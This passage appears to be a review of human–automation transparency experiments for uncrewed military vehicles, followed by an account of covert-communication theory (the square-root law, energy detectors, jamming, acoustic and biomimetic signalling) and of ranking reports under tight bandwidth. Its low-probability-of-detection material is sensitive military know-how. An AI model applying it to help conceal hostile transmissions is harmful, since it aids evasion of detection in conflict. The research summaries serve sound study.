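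The value of an operator's corrections also depends on how often the planner is wrong. Suppose the planner is right in a fraction r of missions, and the operator accepts good plans at rate a and rejects bad ones at rate b. The operator then chooses correctly in ar + b(1 − r) of missions. That beats automatic acceptance only if

r < b / (1 − a + b).

Operators choose correctly more often than they would by accepting every plan only if the planner's accuracy is below 70% with the basic display, 84% with reasoning added, or 88% with the fullest display. If a planner were right 95% of the time, an operator with the best rates in the table would choose correctly in only 89% of missions. Real operators would probably accept more of such a planner's plans, and one disastrous acceptance can outweigh many needless rejections. Still, a planner that is wrong three times in eight gives operators unusually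 many chances to catch a bad plan.

With the fuller displays, participants took no longer to decide and reported no heavier workload. The planner's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but as Bhaskara points out, the information supporting them was always accurate. No participant had to deal with an unfaithful explanation or a faulty sensor, so the experiment shows the value only of explanations that operators can safely believe.

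A second IMPACT study, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), found that participants took longer to respond with the fuller displays, probably because they had more to read. Like the first, it found better decisions and better-calibrated trust with those displays, and no significant rise in workload.

Published accounts of that study differ on what the three displays contained. Stowers and colleagues list plans alone, plans with reasoning, and plans with reasoning and uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, all three displays included the reasoning, the second added projections, and the third also added uncertainty. If everyone saw the reasoning, it cannot explain why some participants decided better than others.

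### Do operators understand more?

A participant can choose the right plan without understanding the situation, so some researchers test situation awareness separately. Selkowitz and colleagues did this with the Autonomous Squad Member, the small robot that carries an infantry squad's supplies. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot. Each time the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about its status, its reasons and what would happen next.

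Each participant used four versions of the display and knew the robot's current status equally well with all of them. Adding predictions to a display of status and reasoning helped people understand the robot's reasons and project what would happen next. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores.

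The reasoning icon by itself did not measurably improve people's understanding of the robot's reasons. Predictions helped more, although they belong to a different level of the SAT model. Perhaps a forecast that the battery will run low explains a shortcut better than a "battery" icon does.

An earlier test of the robot's display found no such benefit. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw the robot's status, the second also saw the regions that helped or hindered it, and the third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload, and trust rose over the session only in the second group. Boyce and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that such displays have the potential to improve soldiers' situation awareness,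 which their results do not support. With about 15 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect like the one Selkowitz found.

### When an extra fact makes things worse

The convoy experiment with the fog report was one of a pair. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised three vehicles: the one they were riding in, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle. They had several jobs to do at once. A program called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. Depending on their group, participants saw only the recommendation, the recommendation with a reason, or the recommendation with a reason and the age of the information.

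In the first experiment, the map showed possible events on the current route but nothing about the alternative. Giving the reason for a recommendation made participants less likely to accept bad ones. When the message also gave the age of the information, participants did about as badly as those who saw no reason.

The researchers describe this as complacency, but they leave open the possibility that operators let the machine decide because they recognise that they don't know enough to overrule it.

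In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Giving the reason now had little effect on complacency, but showing the age of the information again went with poorer performance and quicker decisions. The quick decisions suggest that participants had stopped weighing the advice, since having more to read might be expected to slow them down.

Personality mattered more in this experiment. People who reported little tendency towards complacency did better than others when RoboLeader gave reasons. But the reasons hurt people with a strong tendency more than they helped those with little.

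A designer who relied on participants' opinions would have been misled. In the first experiment, those who saw the reason without its age chose best, but they trusted RoboLeader less than the other groups did and, according to Bhaskara, rated the interface as less usable. Similarly, in IMPACT, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, found that usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty, even though performance rose. A display may help people by making them think, which may also be why they dislike it.

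Even up-to-date information can make people perform worse. In one experiment from an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, participants planned routes for soldiers on foot accompanied by a robot. People who saw the reasoning behind the route information used less fuel than people who saw only the basic information. However, people who also saw predictions of resource use did worse than those who saw the reasoning alone.

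Participants in these studies generally didn't report working harder with the fuller displays, which doesn't fit well with Bhaskara's suggestion that too much information may overwhelm operators. In the convoy experiments, at least, the problem seems to have been a single ambiguous fact that they did not know how to use. A shorter message containing the same fact might have done as much harm.

### Where the early studies conflict

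Bhaskara's review covers five early studies, including the work of Mercado, Selkowitz, Stowers and Wright described above. They mostly agree that showing a machine's reasoning helps people to perform better. They also found little effect on workload, and usually none on response time, although the later IMPACT paper is an exception. The studies disagree most about uncertainty:

| Study | What happened when the display added uncertainty |
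|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Correct rejections rose by 14 percentage points; usability stayed the same |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | No further gain in situation awareness; a slight fall in trust that may be chance |
| Stowers and colleagues | Best performance, but the lowest usability ratings |

Bhaskara warns that the early account of the Stowers study lacked the statistics needed to tell whether the differences it reported were more than chance. The studies are also difficult to compare because Mercado's fullest display added information about uncertainty and projections together, whereas Selkowitz added information about uncertainty to a display that already had projections.

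The tasks also differed, which may explain more of the difference in results than the displays do. Mercado's participants had to choose a plan and could check it against messages. If the planner flagged fog's effect on a vehicle's speed as uncertain, they knew what to look for. Selkowitz's participants watched a robot and answered questions, so they had no way to act on a blurred ring around a hazard. Showing uncertainty seems most useful when the operator can investigate it and then act on what they find.

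The evidence on trust is similarly mixed. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which trust rose as displays revealed more, but did not rise further once they showed uncertainty. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, also based on two experiments, warns that showing uncertainty may harm both trust and usability. Neither result is necessarily bad, because an operator who trusts an uncertain planner a little less may be better calibrated. The rejection rates in Mercado's study suggest that this can happen.

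Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, and none tested whether participants had formed an accurate mental model of the machine. The usual theory is that transparency improves understanding, which then improves decisions. The early studies tested transparency's effect on decisions much more than its effect on understanding. They are also not fully independent of one another, because Jessie Chen, who led the work on the SAT model, took part in most of them.

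### Later experiments and reviews

Later reviews support a weaker version of the early result. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The effects varied with the task and with how well designers integrated the extra information into the main display.

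A group of Australian researchers, including Bhaskara, Shayne Loft and Monica Tatasciore, has since studied these conditions more closely. Their participants choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with the help of software that is sometimes wrong. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), Loft and colleagues let participants pay a small fee to check the advice with a calculator, and varied how much money depended on each decision. Greater transparency made participants less likely to pay for a check but did not make their decisions more accurate.

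Operators may skip a separate check because the display already contains what they need to judge the advice, in which case skipping it saves time. They may also skip it because a detailed display looks trustworthy. The first reason is plausible in this experiment because accuracy did not fall. But if an explanation draws on data from a faulty sensor, skipping the check could be a serious mistake.

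Bhaskara's review asked whether transparency still helps busy operators. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) tested this in *Do Concurrent Task Demands Impact the Benefit of Automation Transparency?* by giving some participants a second task at the same time. Participants who only managed the vehicles used the advice more accurately when it was more transparent. Greater transparency made those with a second task faster, more trusting and more inclined to agree with the software.

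Another experiment added a label on each trial showing whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. More transparency about the advice again improved accuracy, and it also made decisions faster and lowered workload. The confidence label made no overall difference, but when confidence was low, people rejected more bad advice and also more good advice. In signal detection terms, they became more suspicious of all advice rather than better at telling good from bad. A confidence label alone does not show operators what might be wrong with the advice.

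Research on AI advice in general is less encouraging than research on vehicle displays. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schemmer and colleagues combined the results of many experiments. People given both advice and explanations did better than people without help, but no better than people given the advice alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

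An experiment also needs to measure how people would do without the machine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 106 experiments that allow this comparison. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The usual A-or-B design does not measure what participants would have chosen without advice. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes one remedy. Some participants judged a flight plan from six measures of its quality before they saw the AI recommendation and decided again afterwards, so the researchers could see what the recommendation had changed.

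These broader findings don't overturn the IMPACT results, because IMPACT participants knew things that the planner had missed, and the explanation showed them where that knowledge mattered. In many general experiments, the person and the AI system judge the same text or picture. If the system is better at the task, an explanation gives the person little basis for correcting it. Transparency should therefore help most when operator and vehicle know different things, as they often do on a real mission.

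### Designers and handlers

Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on military ethics, argues in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that explanations mainly help the people who design a system and find its faults, and matter much less to the "users and handlers" who deploy it. He puts more weight on human–machine teaming, in which people learn how to work with a system. He also warns that explanations may give people an unjustified impression that a system is unlikely to make mistakes.

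The word "handler" suggests an analogy with working dogs. A handler can't ask a dog why it has stopped, but can learn from long practice that it is reliable in open country and easily distracted near food. An operator might similarly learn that a vehicle classifies ships well in calm water but confuses them in heavy traffic. That knowledge helps the operator decide when to send the vehicle, and doesn't require a message from it.

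Some of the evidence supports Wood. Busy participants in Tatasciore's experiment relied on transparent advice, and Bansal's participants found explanations persuasive even when the recommendation was wrong. In the second convoy experiment, participants' tendency towards complacency affected the outcome more than the explanations did, which is a reason to select and train operators carefully.

The IMPACT results are hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations matter little to users. The planner was right five times in eight, so an operator who knew only that rate could do no better than accept every plan and be right 62.5% of the time. Participants with the fullest display were right 86% of the time. To judge a particular recommendation, an operator needs to know whether that one is wrong, which the planner's overall failure rate doesn't show.

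A good operator might also have learned that the planner tends to go wrong when the commander's priorities have changed, and so check for that each time. With such knowledge, the operator might do almost as well as someone with the fullest display. But to learn it, the operator has to find out what information the planner uses, which is part of what a transparent interface would show. Training and explanation therefore overlap. Training supplies general knowledge about the machine in advance, and an explanation during the mission applies it to one decision.

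Handlers also need experience. A dog handler sees hundreds of searches and soon learns which ones went wrong. The operator of an autonomous submarine that spends three months at sea may complete only a few missions a year, and might never find out which ships the submarine misclassified. A software update can also change the vehicle's behaviour overnight, making some of the operator's knowledge out of date. Simulators could give operators more practice, as long as the simulated vehicle fails in the same ways as the real one.

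None of these experiments can settle the dispute, because none compared experienced handlers with novices who received explanations. Most participants were students with brief training. Explanations may help them by supplying knowledge that experienced operators already have, in which case the experiments overstate how much explanations help professionals. But professionals may instead get more from explanations, because they can tell when one doesn't make sense. The case for training is stronger when the vehicle keeps silent, because the operator can't count on receiving an explanation at the time.

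### The link that the experiments assumed

Operators in the experiments received continuous information that a hidden vehicle could rarely send. In the convoy studies, the control station showed live camera images from the vehicles. IMPACT participants monitored their vehicles' position and status, and the Autonomous Squad Member's display kept showing its location and resources. The published descriptions of these studies do not mention any broken links or periods when a vehicle deliberately stopped reporting.

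Some forms of transparency would be especially hard to maintain over a weak link. In an experiment in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), a robot searched buildings and advised participants whether to wear heavy armour. The simplest display showed whether gunmen were present and what the robot recommended. The fullest display also included seven thermal images from inside the building, so that participants could look for themselves. A hidden vehicle might be able to send a message as short as "gunmen present", but sending seven images would take much longer.

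The IMPACT results apply best before launch. Operators can choose between two plans without a link to a vehicle at sea, because the planning software can run at the base, where they can study its reasoning. An operator who knows the commander's intent has changed can also correct the plan while the vehicle is still in harbour. The finding that seeing the software's reasoning and uncertainty helps people reject bad plans should therefore hold for hidden vehicles, at least for decisions made before they leave.

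The IMPACT results apply less well once the vehicle is on its own. In IMPACT, the participant had information that the planner lacked and could act on it immediately. After two hours of silence, the reconnaissance vehicle may have detected a ship's engine that the operator doesn't know about, while the operator may have received intelligence that never reached the vehicle. If the operator then broadcasts an order based on the original plan, it could override a decision based on better information. Participants in the laboratory had high rates of correct rejection, but everything on their screens was current, so those rates don't show that operators can avoid this mistake.

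The Selkowitz results depend even more on a live link. Participants answered questions about a robot while its display was still running, so their scores measure what people understand with the information in front of them. A supervisor of a silent vehicle has to remember the last report and estimate what has happened since. The experiments did not measure how quickly that understanding fades, or whether a more detailed report would make it last longer.

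The convoy studies come closest to the conditions of an intermittent link, because some participants were told how old their information was. Almost everything that a hidden vehicle reports will be old when the operator reads it. Designers therefore can't simply leave out its age, but the review by Chen's group suggests that the effect of showing it might be different if the information were less ambiguous. A display could, for instance, show how far a ship may have moved since the report. A ship that was travelling at 10 knots an hour ago could now be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of its reported position, and a circle of that size on the map is more informative than the words "1 hour".

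## How reporting can give a vehicle away

The circle drawn around a vehicle's last reported position keeps growing until the vehicle reports again, but a hostile listener may pick up that report. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft sends a short radio message saying that it has found its ship. Part of the signal reaches the operator's receiver, and part reaches the listener. The receiver has to recover the whole message, while the listener's job is much easier. Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio* that the listener needs to learn only whether anyone is transmitting, which is one bit of information.

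### What the listener has to decide

Every receiver picks up noise from its surroundings and its own electronics, even when nobody is transmitting. The simplest detector adds up all the energy it receives over some period and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. It works without the vehicle's encryption key or any information about its code.

The listener can mistakenly sound an alarm when nobody is transmitting (a false alarm) or fail to sound one when somebody is (a missed detection). Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed detections more common.

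Suppose the listener takes 10,000 measurements in one second, and noise contributes an average of one unit of energy to each. The total will typically be within about 141 of 10,000, where 141 is the square root of 2 × 10,000. If the alarm goes off whenever the total exceeds 10,180, noise alone sets it off 10% of the time. If the vehicle's signal adds 50 units, the alarm goes off 18% of the time. If the signal adds 500 units, the alarm goes off more than 98% of the time.

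A listener could also ignore the receiver and raise the alarm at random 10% of the time. That would give a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 90%. The two rates add up to 1 for any such blind guess, as *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (2015) notes. Researchers therefore call a transmission covert if the rates still add up to nearly 1 when the listener uses the best possible detector:

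false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small number that the sender chooses. For the 50-unit signal, the sum is 0.92 with the threshold above and about 0.86 with the best threshold.

A false-alarm rate of 10% per second means 360 false alarms an hour, too many for any navy to investigate. A real listener would set a higher threshold or measure for longer, but one that already expects a vehicle in the area can act on weaker evidence. After an alarm, even a rough bearing on the signal may be enough to send out a patrol.

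### Power and range

The obvious precaution is to transmit at lower power. In free space, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, because the signal spreads over a growing sphere. So the greatest distance at which a receiver can use a signal is proportional to the square root of the transmitted power.

If a 100-watt transmitter has a useful range of 50 km and a listener can detect it from 100 km away, then at 1 watt those distances fall to 5 km and 10 km. Both ranges shrink tenfold, so the listener can still detect the signal from twice as far away as the operator can read it. The lower power makes the area in which a listener could detect the vehicle a hundred times smaller, but it also requires a friendly receiver within 5 km.

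Obstacles and the ground can make received power fall faster than the inverse square of distance. Li, Towsley and Goeckel (2020), in *Covert Communication in Continuous-Time Systems*, use a general model in which power falls with distance raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 4 instead of 2, a hundredfold cut in power reduces both ranges only to about a third.

A directional antenna changes the ratio between the two ranges because it concentrates power towards the intended receiver. If it sends a hundredth as much power sideways as forwards, a listener at the side has to be ten times closer than one in the beam to detect the signal. However, the vehicle must know where to point the antenna, every antenna leaks some power in other directions, and anyone in the beam receives the signal at full strength.

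Spreading the signal over more frequencies also makes it harder to detect. In the usual method, described in *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015), the sender multiplies the signal by a fast random sequence. This spreads its energy over a much wider band, so the power at each frequency can drop below the noise. The intended receiver uses the same sequence to reconstruct the signal. A listener without the sequence has to search the whole band and collects the noise from all of it.

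A vehicle can avoid detection by finishing a brief message before a listener has gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm, but a shorter message needs a stronger signal to carry the same information. *LPD Communication* (2019) models this with a listener who checks continuously for a change in the incoming signal. In its numerical results, how well this worked against some types of detector also depended heavily on how long the detector had been running when the transmission began.

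### The square-root law

A vehicle might send very faintly for a very long time, but that also gives a listener longer to measure. Suppose the 50-unit signal continues at the same strength for 100 seconds. It adds 5,000 units to a total of a million, while the typical chance variation grows only from 141 to 1,414. With the same false-alarm rate, a listener who catches the signal 18% of the time after one second catches it about 99% of the time after 100. To stay as well hidden as it was after one second, the vehicle may add only 500 units over the 100 seconds, instead of 5,000.

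This is the idea behind the square-root law, which Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012). A "channel use" is one opportunity to send a symbol and corresponds to one measurement in the example. Over n channel uses, chance variation in the noise grows as √n, so the total energy the vehicle can hide also grows as √n. The energy per use, P, must therefore shrink as c/√n, where the constant c depends on how well the message must be hidden.

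The rest follows from a standard formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry. If the receiver's noise is also one unit, each use carries at most ½ log₂(1 + P) bits, which is about 0.72P when P is small. Over n uses, that gives

n × 0.72 × c/√n = 0.72 c√n bits.

In the example, c is 0.5, so the vehicle can hide at most about 0.36√n bits:

| Listening time | Channel uses | Bits hidden | Bits per use |
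|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10,000 | 36 | 0.0036 |
| 4 seconds | 40,000 | 72 | 0.0018 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000,000 | 360 | 0.00036 |
| 1 hour | 36,000,000 | 2,160 | 0.00006 |

Quadrupling the number of channel uses only doubles the number of bits that can be sent undetected, so the rate per use tends to zero as the number of uses grows. In an hour, about 270 characters of text can be sent undetected. A 100-kilobyte photograph would take more than 15 years, while an open link carrying one bit per use could send it in 80 seconds.

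The vehicle must share one allowance among all its reports. If it sent 36 hidden bits every second for an hour, it would send 60 times as much as the table allows for that hour, and a listener who had recorded the whole hour could add up the evidence. Bash and his co-authors showed that no code avoids this limit. A vehicle that tries to send faster than the law permits will, given enough uses, either be detected or fail to deliver its message reliably.

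Widening the band has the same effect as transmitting for longer. A band a hundred times as wide gives a hundred times as many channel uses per second but only ten times as many hidden bits, so the law also applies to spread signals. With that wider band, the photograph would take 57 days. Distance can matter more. Compared with when the listener and receiver are equally far from the vehicle, the vehicle can transmit with four times the power and hide about four times as many bits if the listener is twice as far away as the receiver, but only a quarter as many if the listener is half as far away.

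### What the law assumes

The proof holds even if the listener knows how the vehicle builds its signals, when it would transmit and how strong the noise is on average, and can use any detector. But it assumes that the listener cannot control the random noise and does not have a secret that the vehicle shares with its receiver. It also assumes that the noise follows a particular bell-curve distribution and affects both the listener and the receiver.

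The receiver can use the shared secret to find the few of the n channel uses that carry symbols and ignore the rest. *Hiding Information in Noise* describes a scheme in which the secret is longer than the message. If the two sides agreed on the secret over a channel that the adversary is watching, they would reveal that they intend to communicate. Somebody therefore has to load an autonomous vehicle with enough of the secret for the whole mission before launch. On some channels, the sender can do without a shared secret if the adversary's reception is worse than the receiver's.

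*Quantum-secure covert communication on bosonic channels* (Bash, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) proves that covert communication over optical links is impossible if the adversary controls all the noise, because a single detected photon would reveal the sender. But heat always produces some noise that no adversary controls, and the square-root law applies whenever such noise is present.

### Published exceptions

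Some papers describe ways to hide a fixed number of bits per channel use, so that the total over n uses grows in proportion to n instead of √n. The best-known method works when the listener is unsure how strong the noise should be, and so can't tell whether a slightly high reading comes from a transmitter or from stronger noise.

The listener's uncertainty about the noise may not last. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a listener can estimate the noise while the vehicle isn't transmitting, after which the square-root law applies again. A vehicle that is silent for most of a three-month mission gives the listener plenty of time to do this. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) adds that the early analyses assumed the worst possible noise level for the listener, so they can't guarantee that a signal is hidden at more typical levels.

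A friendly jammer can keep a listener uncertain about whether the sender is transmitting. In *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), the jammer transmits whether or not the sender does and needs no coordination with it. Because the jammer's power varies randomly, the listener has no steady background against which to notice an added signal. The paper claimed that this worked against any detector, but Li and colleagues found a better detector by treating the signal as continuous instead of as a series of separate measurements. Their detector picks out and subtracts the jammer's interference. They then designed a scheme in which sender and jammer both emit pulses at random moments, so that even a listener who can count every pulse can't tell whose they are. The jamming is itself an obvious sign that something is going on, which limits its value to a vehicle that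 must keep its presence secret.

Keeping the time of transmission secret lets a sender hide more data, but the gain grows slowly with the number of possible times. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) considers a sender that secretly picks one of T time slots, each n symbols long. The number of bits it can send undetected grows as √(n log T), up to a limit of n. Going from a thousand slots to a million therefore adds only about 41%.

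Other exceptions depend on the channel. Wang, Wornell and Zheng's *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) proves that the law holds on a broad class of digital channels if no mixture of transmitted symbols looks to the listener exactly like silence. If some mixture does, the sender can use it freely, provided the intended receiver can still tell the symbols apart. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) gives an example in which the listener uses a simple threshold detector and the sender knows the threshold. A vehicle could seldom count on knowing this about an enemy's equipment.

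The square-root law also applies when a vehicle hides its signal behind somebody else's broadcast, at least if the listener can subtract that broadcast. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) models a listener that removes the public signal as well as possible and examines what remains. The subtraction is never perfect, and the leftover error acts as extra noise. If that error is as strong as the receiver noise, the vehicle can hide twice as many bits, but the total still grows only as √n.

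### Tests of the law and models of drones

The 2015 optical study included a laboratory test with laser pulses, in which false counts in the detectors were the noise. The test compared a "careful" sender, who followed the law, with "careless" ones, and the results supported the theory.

Bali and colleagues say theirs is the first experimental confirmation with radio. They connected a sender, a receiver, a listener and a noise generator by shielded cable, so nothing travelled through the air. They ran 1,000 trials at each of eight transmission lengths, from 0.5 to 5.6 seconds. They set the signal so that, if a transmission was as likely as not, the listener would be wrong about whether one had occurred at least 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

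When the sender followed the law, the best detector's error rate stayed level however long the transmission lasted. When the sender kept transmitting at a constant rate, the error rate fell quickly with time. The simple energy detector did poorly even against this constant-rate sender, although it succeeded in a separate test at a higher transmission rate. A poorly equipped listener may therefore miss signals that are detectable in theory, but the quality of the listener's equipment is unknown in advance.

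A covert sender also has to do without the signals that phones and other radios continually exchange to synchronise and check the link, because these would use up the tiny amount of power it can transmit. In the experiment, Bali's team instead relied on a shared clock and put a short reference signal in every pulse. A vehicle and its operator would each need a very accurate clock. The team also began every trial with an openly detectable signal to mark the start, so the test didn't hide the whole exchange.

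The researchers' equipment emitted more than it would in theory. Some power leaked out at three and five times the intended frequency, and the transmitter gave off a faint signal even when it was sending only zeros. They expect filters and calibration to reduce this. An operator who orders "silence" still needs to know whether the radio is off or just has nothing to send.

Recent work on drones consists largely of mathematical models for choosing a flight path and transmission power together. *Low-Altitude UAV-Carried Movable Antenna for Joint Wireless Power Transfer and Covert Communications* (2025) models a drone that recharges ground sensors by radio while hiding its own status reports from a single listener. The model assumes that the drone can locate the listener with radar or a camera. Radar would be a poor choice for a vehicle that must stay hidden, because its signal is far stronger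 than the report's.

*Energy-Efficient UAV Covert Communications via Metaheuristic Optimization* (2026) models a harder case. Several listeners jam the link while they listen, and they send their individual detection results to a centre that combines them. The drone knows each listener's position only to within some radius. This is closer to what a real vehicle would face, but a flight path that works in the model still depends on knowing roughly where every listener is, and the path itself may attract attention.

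### Sound under water

Water absorbs most radio signals quickly and scatters light, so submerged vehicles communicate over longer distances mainly by sound. Sound travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres per second. Over 30 km, a report takes 20 seconds to arrive and a reply takes another 20, so an operator can't steer the vehicle closely or stop it quickly.

Acoustic links also have little bandwidth. *Machine Learning Based Biomimetic Underwater Covert Acoustic Communication Method* notes that the available band is too narrow to spread a signal's energy well, and that faint narrowband signals suffer many errors. Under the square-root law, a channel with a hundredth of the bandwidth has a tenth of the already small hidden capacity.

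Any underwater microphone within range can pick up an acoustic modem's signal. Commercial modems commonly transmit at around 184 decibels (on the underwater scale, at one metre from the source), according to *In-network Collaboration for CDMA-based Reliable Underwater Acoustic Communications* (2019). Cutting the power a hundredfold would lower that to 164 decibels. The effect on range is harder to predict than in free space, because as sound spreads through the sea, the water absorbs some of it, and layers at different temperatures and depths bend it.

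Layers of this kind can channel sound a long way. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a trial off La Spezia in November 2025 in which an underwater vehicle measured the speed of sound at different depths and moved to the depth where sound travelled slowest. Sound there stays within a duct and carries much further. This helps the vehicle communicate with another at the same depth, but an enemy microphone in the duct would pick up the signal from just as far away.

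Designers of covert acoustic links use the same methods as radio engineers, chiefly low power and spread signals. *Adaptive AUV Hunting Policy with Covert Communication via Diffusion Model* (2025) applies detection theory to a group of underwater vehicles pursuing a target. The target listens for their messages with the statistically best test, and the vehicles must keep that test's error rates high while they coordinate. *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems* (2026) argues that most such work addresses only how to send messages covertly. Even when a link is available, a message may contribute too little to be worth sending, and sending it may use up an opportunity to send a more important one.

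Some researchers try to disguise the signal instead of making it faint. They encode messages in imitation dolphin whistles, hoping that a listener will hear the sound and dismiss it. Because this aims to prevent recognition rather than detection, the square-root law does not apply, and there is no comparable mathematical guarantee. The disguise also depends on the loudspeaker. In a 2020 lake test across 200 metres, described in *Biomimicking Covert Communication by Time-Frequency Shift Modulation*, the team had to pitch the whistles higher than real dolphins do because the transmitter could not produce the original frequencies. *Acoustic projectors make covert bioacoustic chirplet signals discoverable* reports that underwater loudspeakers can expose such imitations, and describes another lake experiment to check this.

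Very short links may be safer. *Hydrodynamic Whispering* (Yuan-Jie Chen, 2026), a simulation study, proposes that neighbouring vehicles signal by moving the water and sensing the pressure changes, much as fish do. Close to the source, this pressure falls with the square of distance, while that of ordinary sound falls in proportion to distance. At ten times the distance, the signal therefore has a ten-thousandth of its power, compared with a hundredth for ordinary sound. It could not reach an operator on shore, so at best a vehicle could pass its report to a neighbour, which would then have to carry it somewhere safer to transmit.

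### Exposure at the operator's end

A control station that sends orders can be detected by its transmissions, just as the vehicle can, and drone operators in Ukraine have found that people may die if it is located. An operator can place the transmitting antenna well away and connect it by cable, so that a bearing on the signal leads to the antenna and not to the person. This doesn't hide that somebody is controlling a vehicle.

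A station that is allowed to be noisy can do better by broadcasting at the same strength all the time and filling the gaps between orders with meaningless data. A listener then couldn't tell from the broadcast when the operator had sent an order. *Hiding Information in Noise* notes that hidden messages can flow at a steady rate when the listener already accepts transmissions as normal. The vehicle can't use this method because it is normally silent. The station must also avoid changing its pattern in response to a report, since a burst of activity could reveal to the listener that a report had just arrived.

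Operators in the field can give themselves away without using a radio. At night, a lit screen can be seen directly or as a glow on the operator's face, and night-vision equipment makes it visible from farther away. Alarms and spoken messages can be heard. Dimming or hooding the screen helps, but a dim display is harder to read, particularly if it shows uncertainty with faint icons, as the Autonomous Squad Member's display does.

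Tactile displays, which communicate through touch, emit no light or loud sound. A belt with eight small vibrating motors, for example, can show the direction of a contact by vibrating on the side nearest to it, which leaves the operator's eyes free to watch for danger. The operator has to learn the signals and may miss one while running or under fire. The motors make a slight noise, and a wireless belt would also transmit radio signals, so a cable is safer.

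A belt that vibrates to indicate one of eight directions conveys only three bits per vibration. A few rhythms could add messages such as "target found" or "plan changed", but the belt can't convey a planner's reasons or a table of alternatives. A soldier may learn from the belt that the robot has turned north, but have to wait until it is safe to use a screen to find out why.

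## Choosing what to report when little can be sent

The designers of a hidden vehicle must decide which few facts are worth sending, much as the designer of a vibrating belt must decide which are worth a vibration. The vehicle can send a few hundred bits, compared with the belt's three. Its designers must make most of these decisions before launch, because software on the vehicle will select what to send without human input.

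### Ranking facts by the decisions they could change

During a mission, an operator can usually only leave the vehicle alone, give it a new task, call it back, or send something else to do the job. A fact is worth transmitting if it could change which of these the operator chooses while there is still time to act. For example, the reconnaissance vehicle should report that it can't get home, but it doesn't need to report whether its battery is at 81% or 74% if either is enough to finish the mission.

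Designers can calculate this benefit, which decision theorists call the value of information. Suppose that, ninety minutes after launch, there is a 10% chance that the vehicle never reached its search area, and that the operator could send a second one. Sending it needlessly means a loss of 10 units, and failing to send it when it is needed means a loss of 60. Without a report, the expected loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6 if the operator waits and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the operator sends the second vehicle, so waiting is better. A report that settled the question would reduce the expected loss from 6 to 0, so it is worth 6 units.

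Transmitting also puts the vehicle at risk. If sending a report brings a 2% chance of losing a vehicle worth 500 units, the expected loss is 10 units, and the vehicle should stay silent. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is 5 units, and the report is just worth sending.

The vehicle could instead report only when it has failed to arrive. It would then transmit in one mission out of ten, so the expected loss from exposure would be only 1 unit, even at the higher risk. But a vehicle that has sunk can't report. If half of the failures are sinkings, the rule is worth 3 units instead of 6, still well above the expected loss.

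A navy would struggle to estimate such figures for a real mission, though even rough ones help to rank facts. A bigger weakness is that designers can only rank facts against decisions they have thought of. If an operator unexpectedly has to decide whether the vehicle could help in a rescue, the designers' list may not include the fact the operator needs.

Some underwater vehicles already rank their messages automatically. Schneider and Schmidt (2010), in *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks*, describe software that they developed while running groups of research vehicles at sea in 2008 and 2009. Each type of message waits in its own queue, and at each opportunity the vehicle sends from the queue with the highest priority:

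priority = importance × (time since that type was last sent) / (time-to-live).

The time-to-live is how long a message of that type remains useful. Urgent types have a shorter one, so they gain priority faster. Suppose a vehicle can transmit once a minute and its two message types each have a time-to-live of 600 seconds. Reports of a detected object have an importance of 9, and routine status reports have an importance of 2. A minute after the last detection report, the next one has a priority of 0.9. A status report has a priority of 0.8 four minutes after the last one and 1.0 after five, so the vehicle sends one every fifth minute. With fixed priorities, as Schneider and Schmidt point out, the operator would get no status reports while the vehicle was tracking something.

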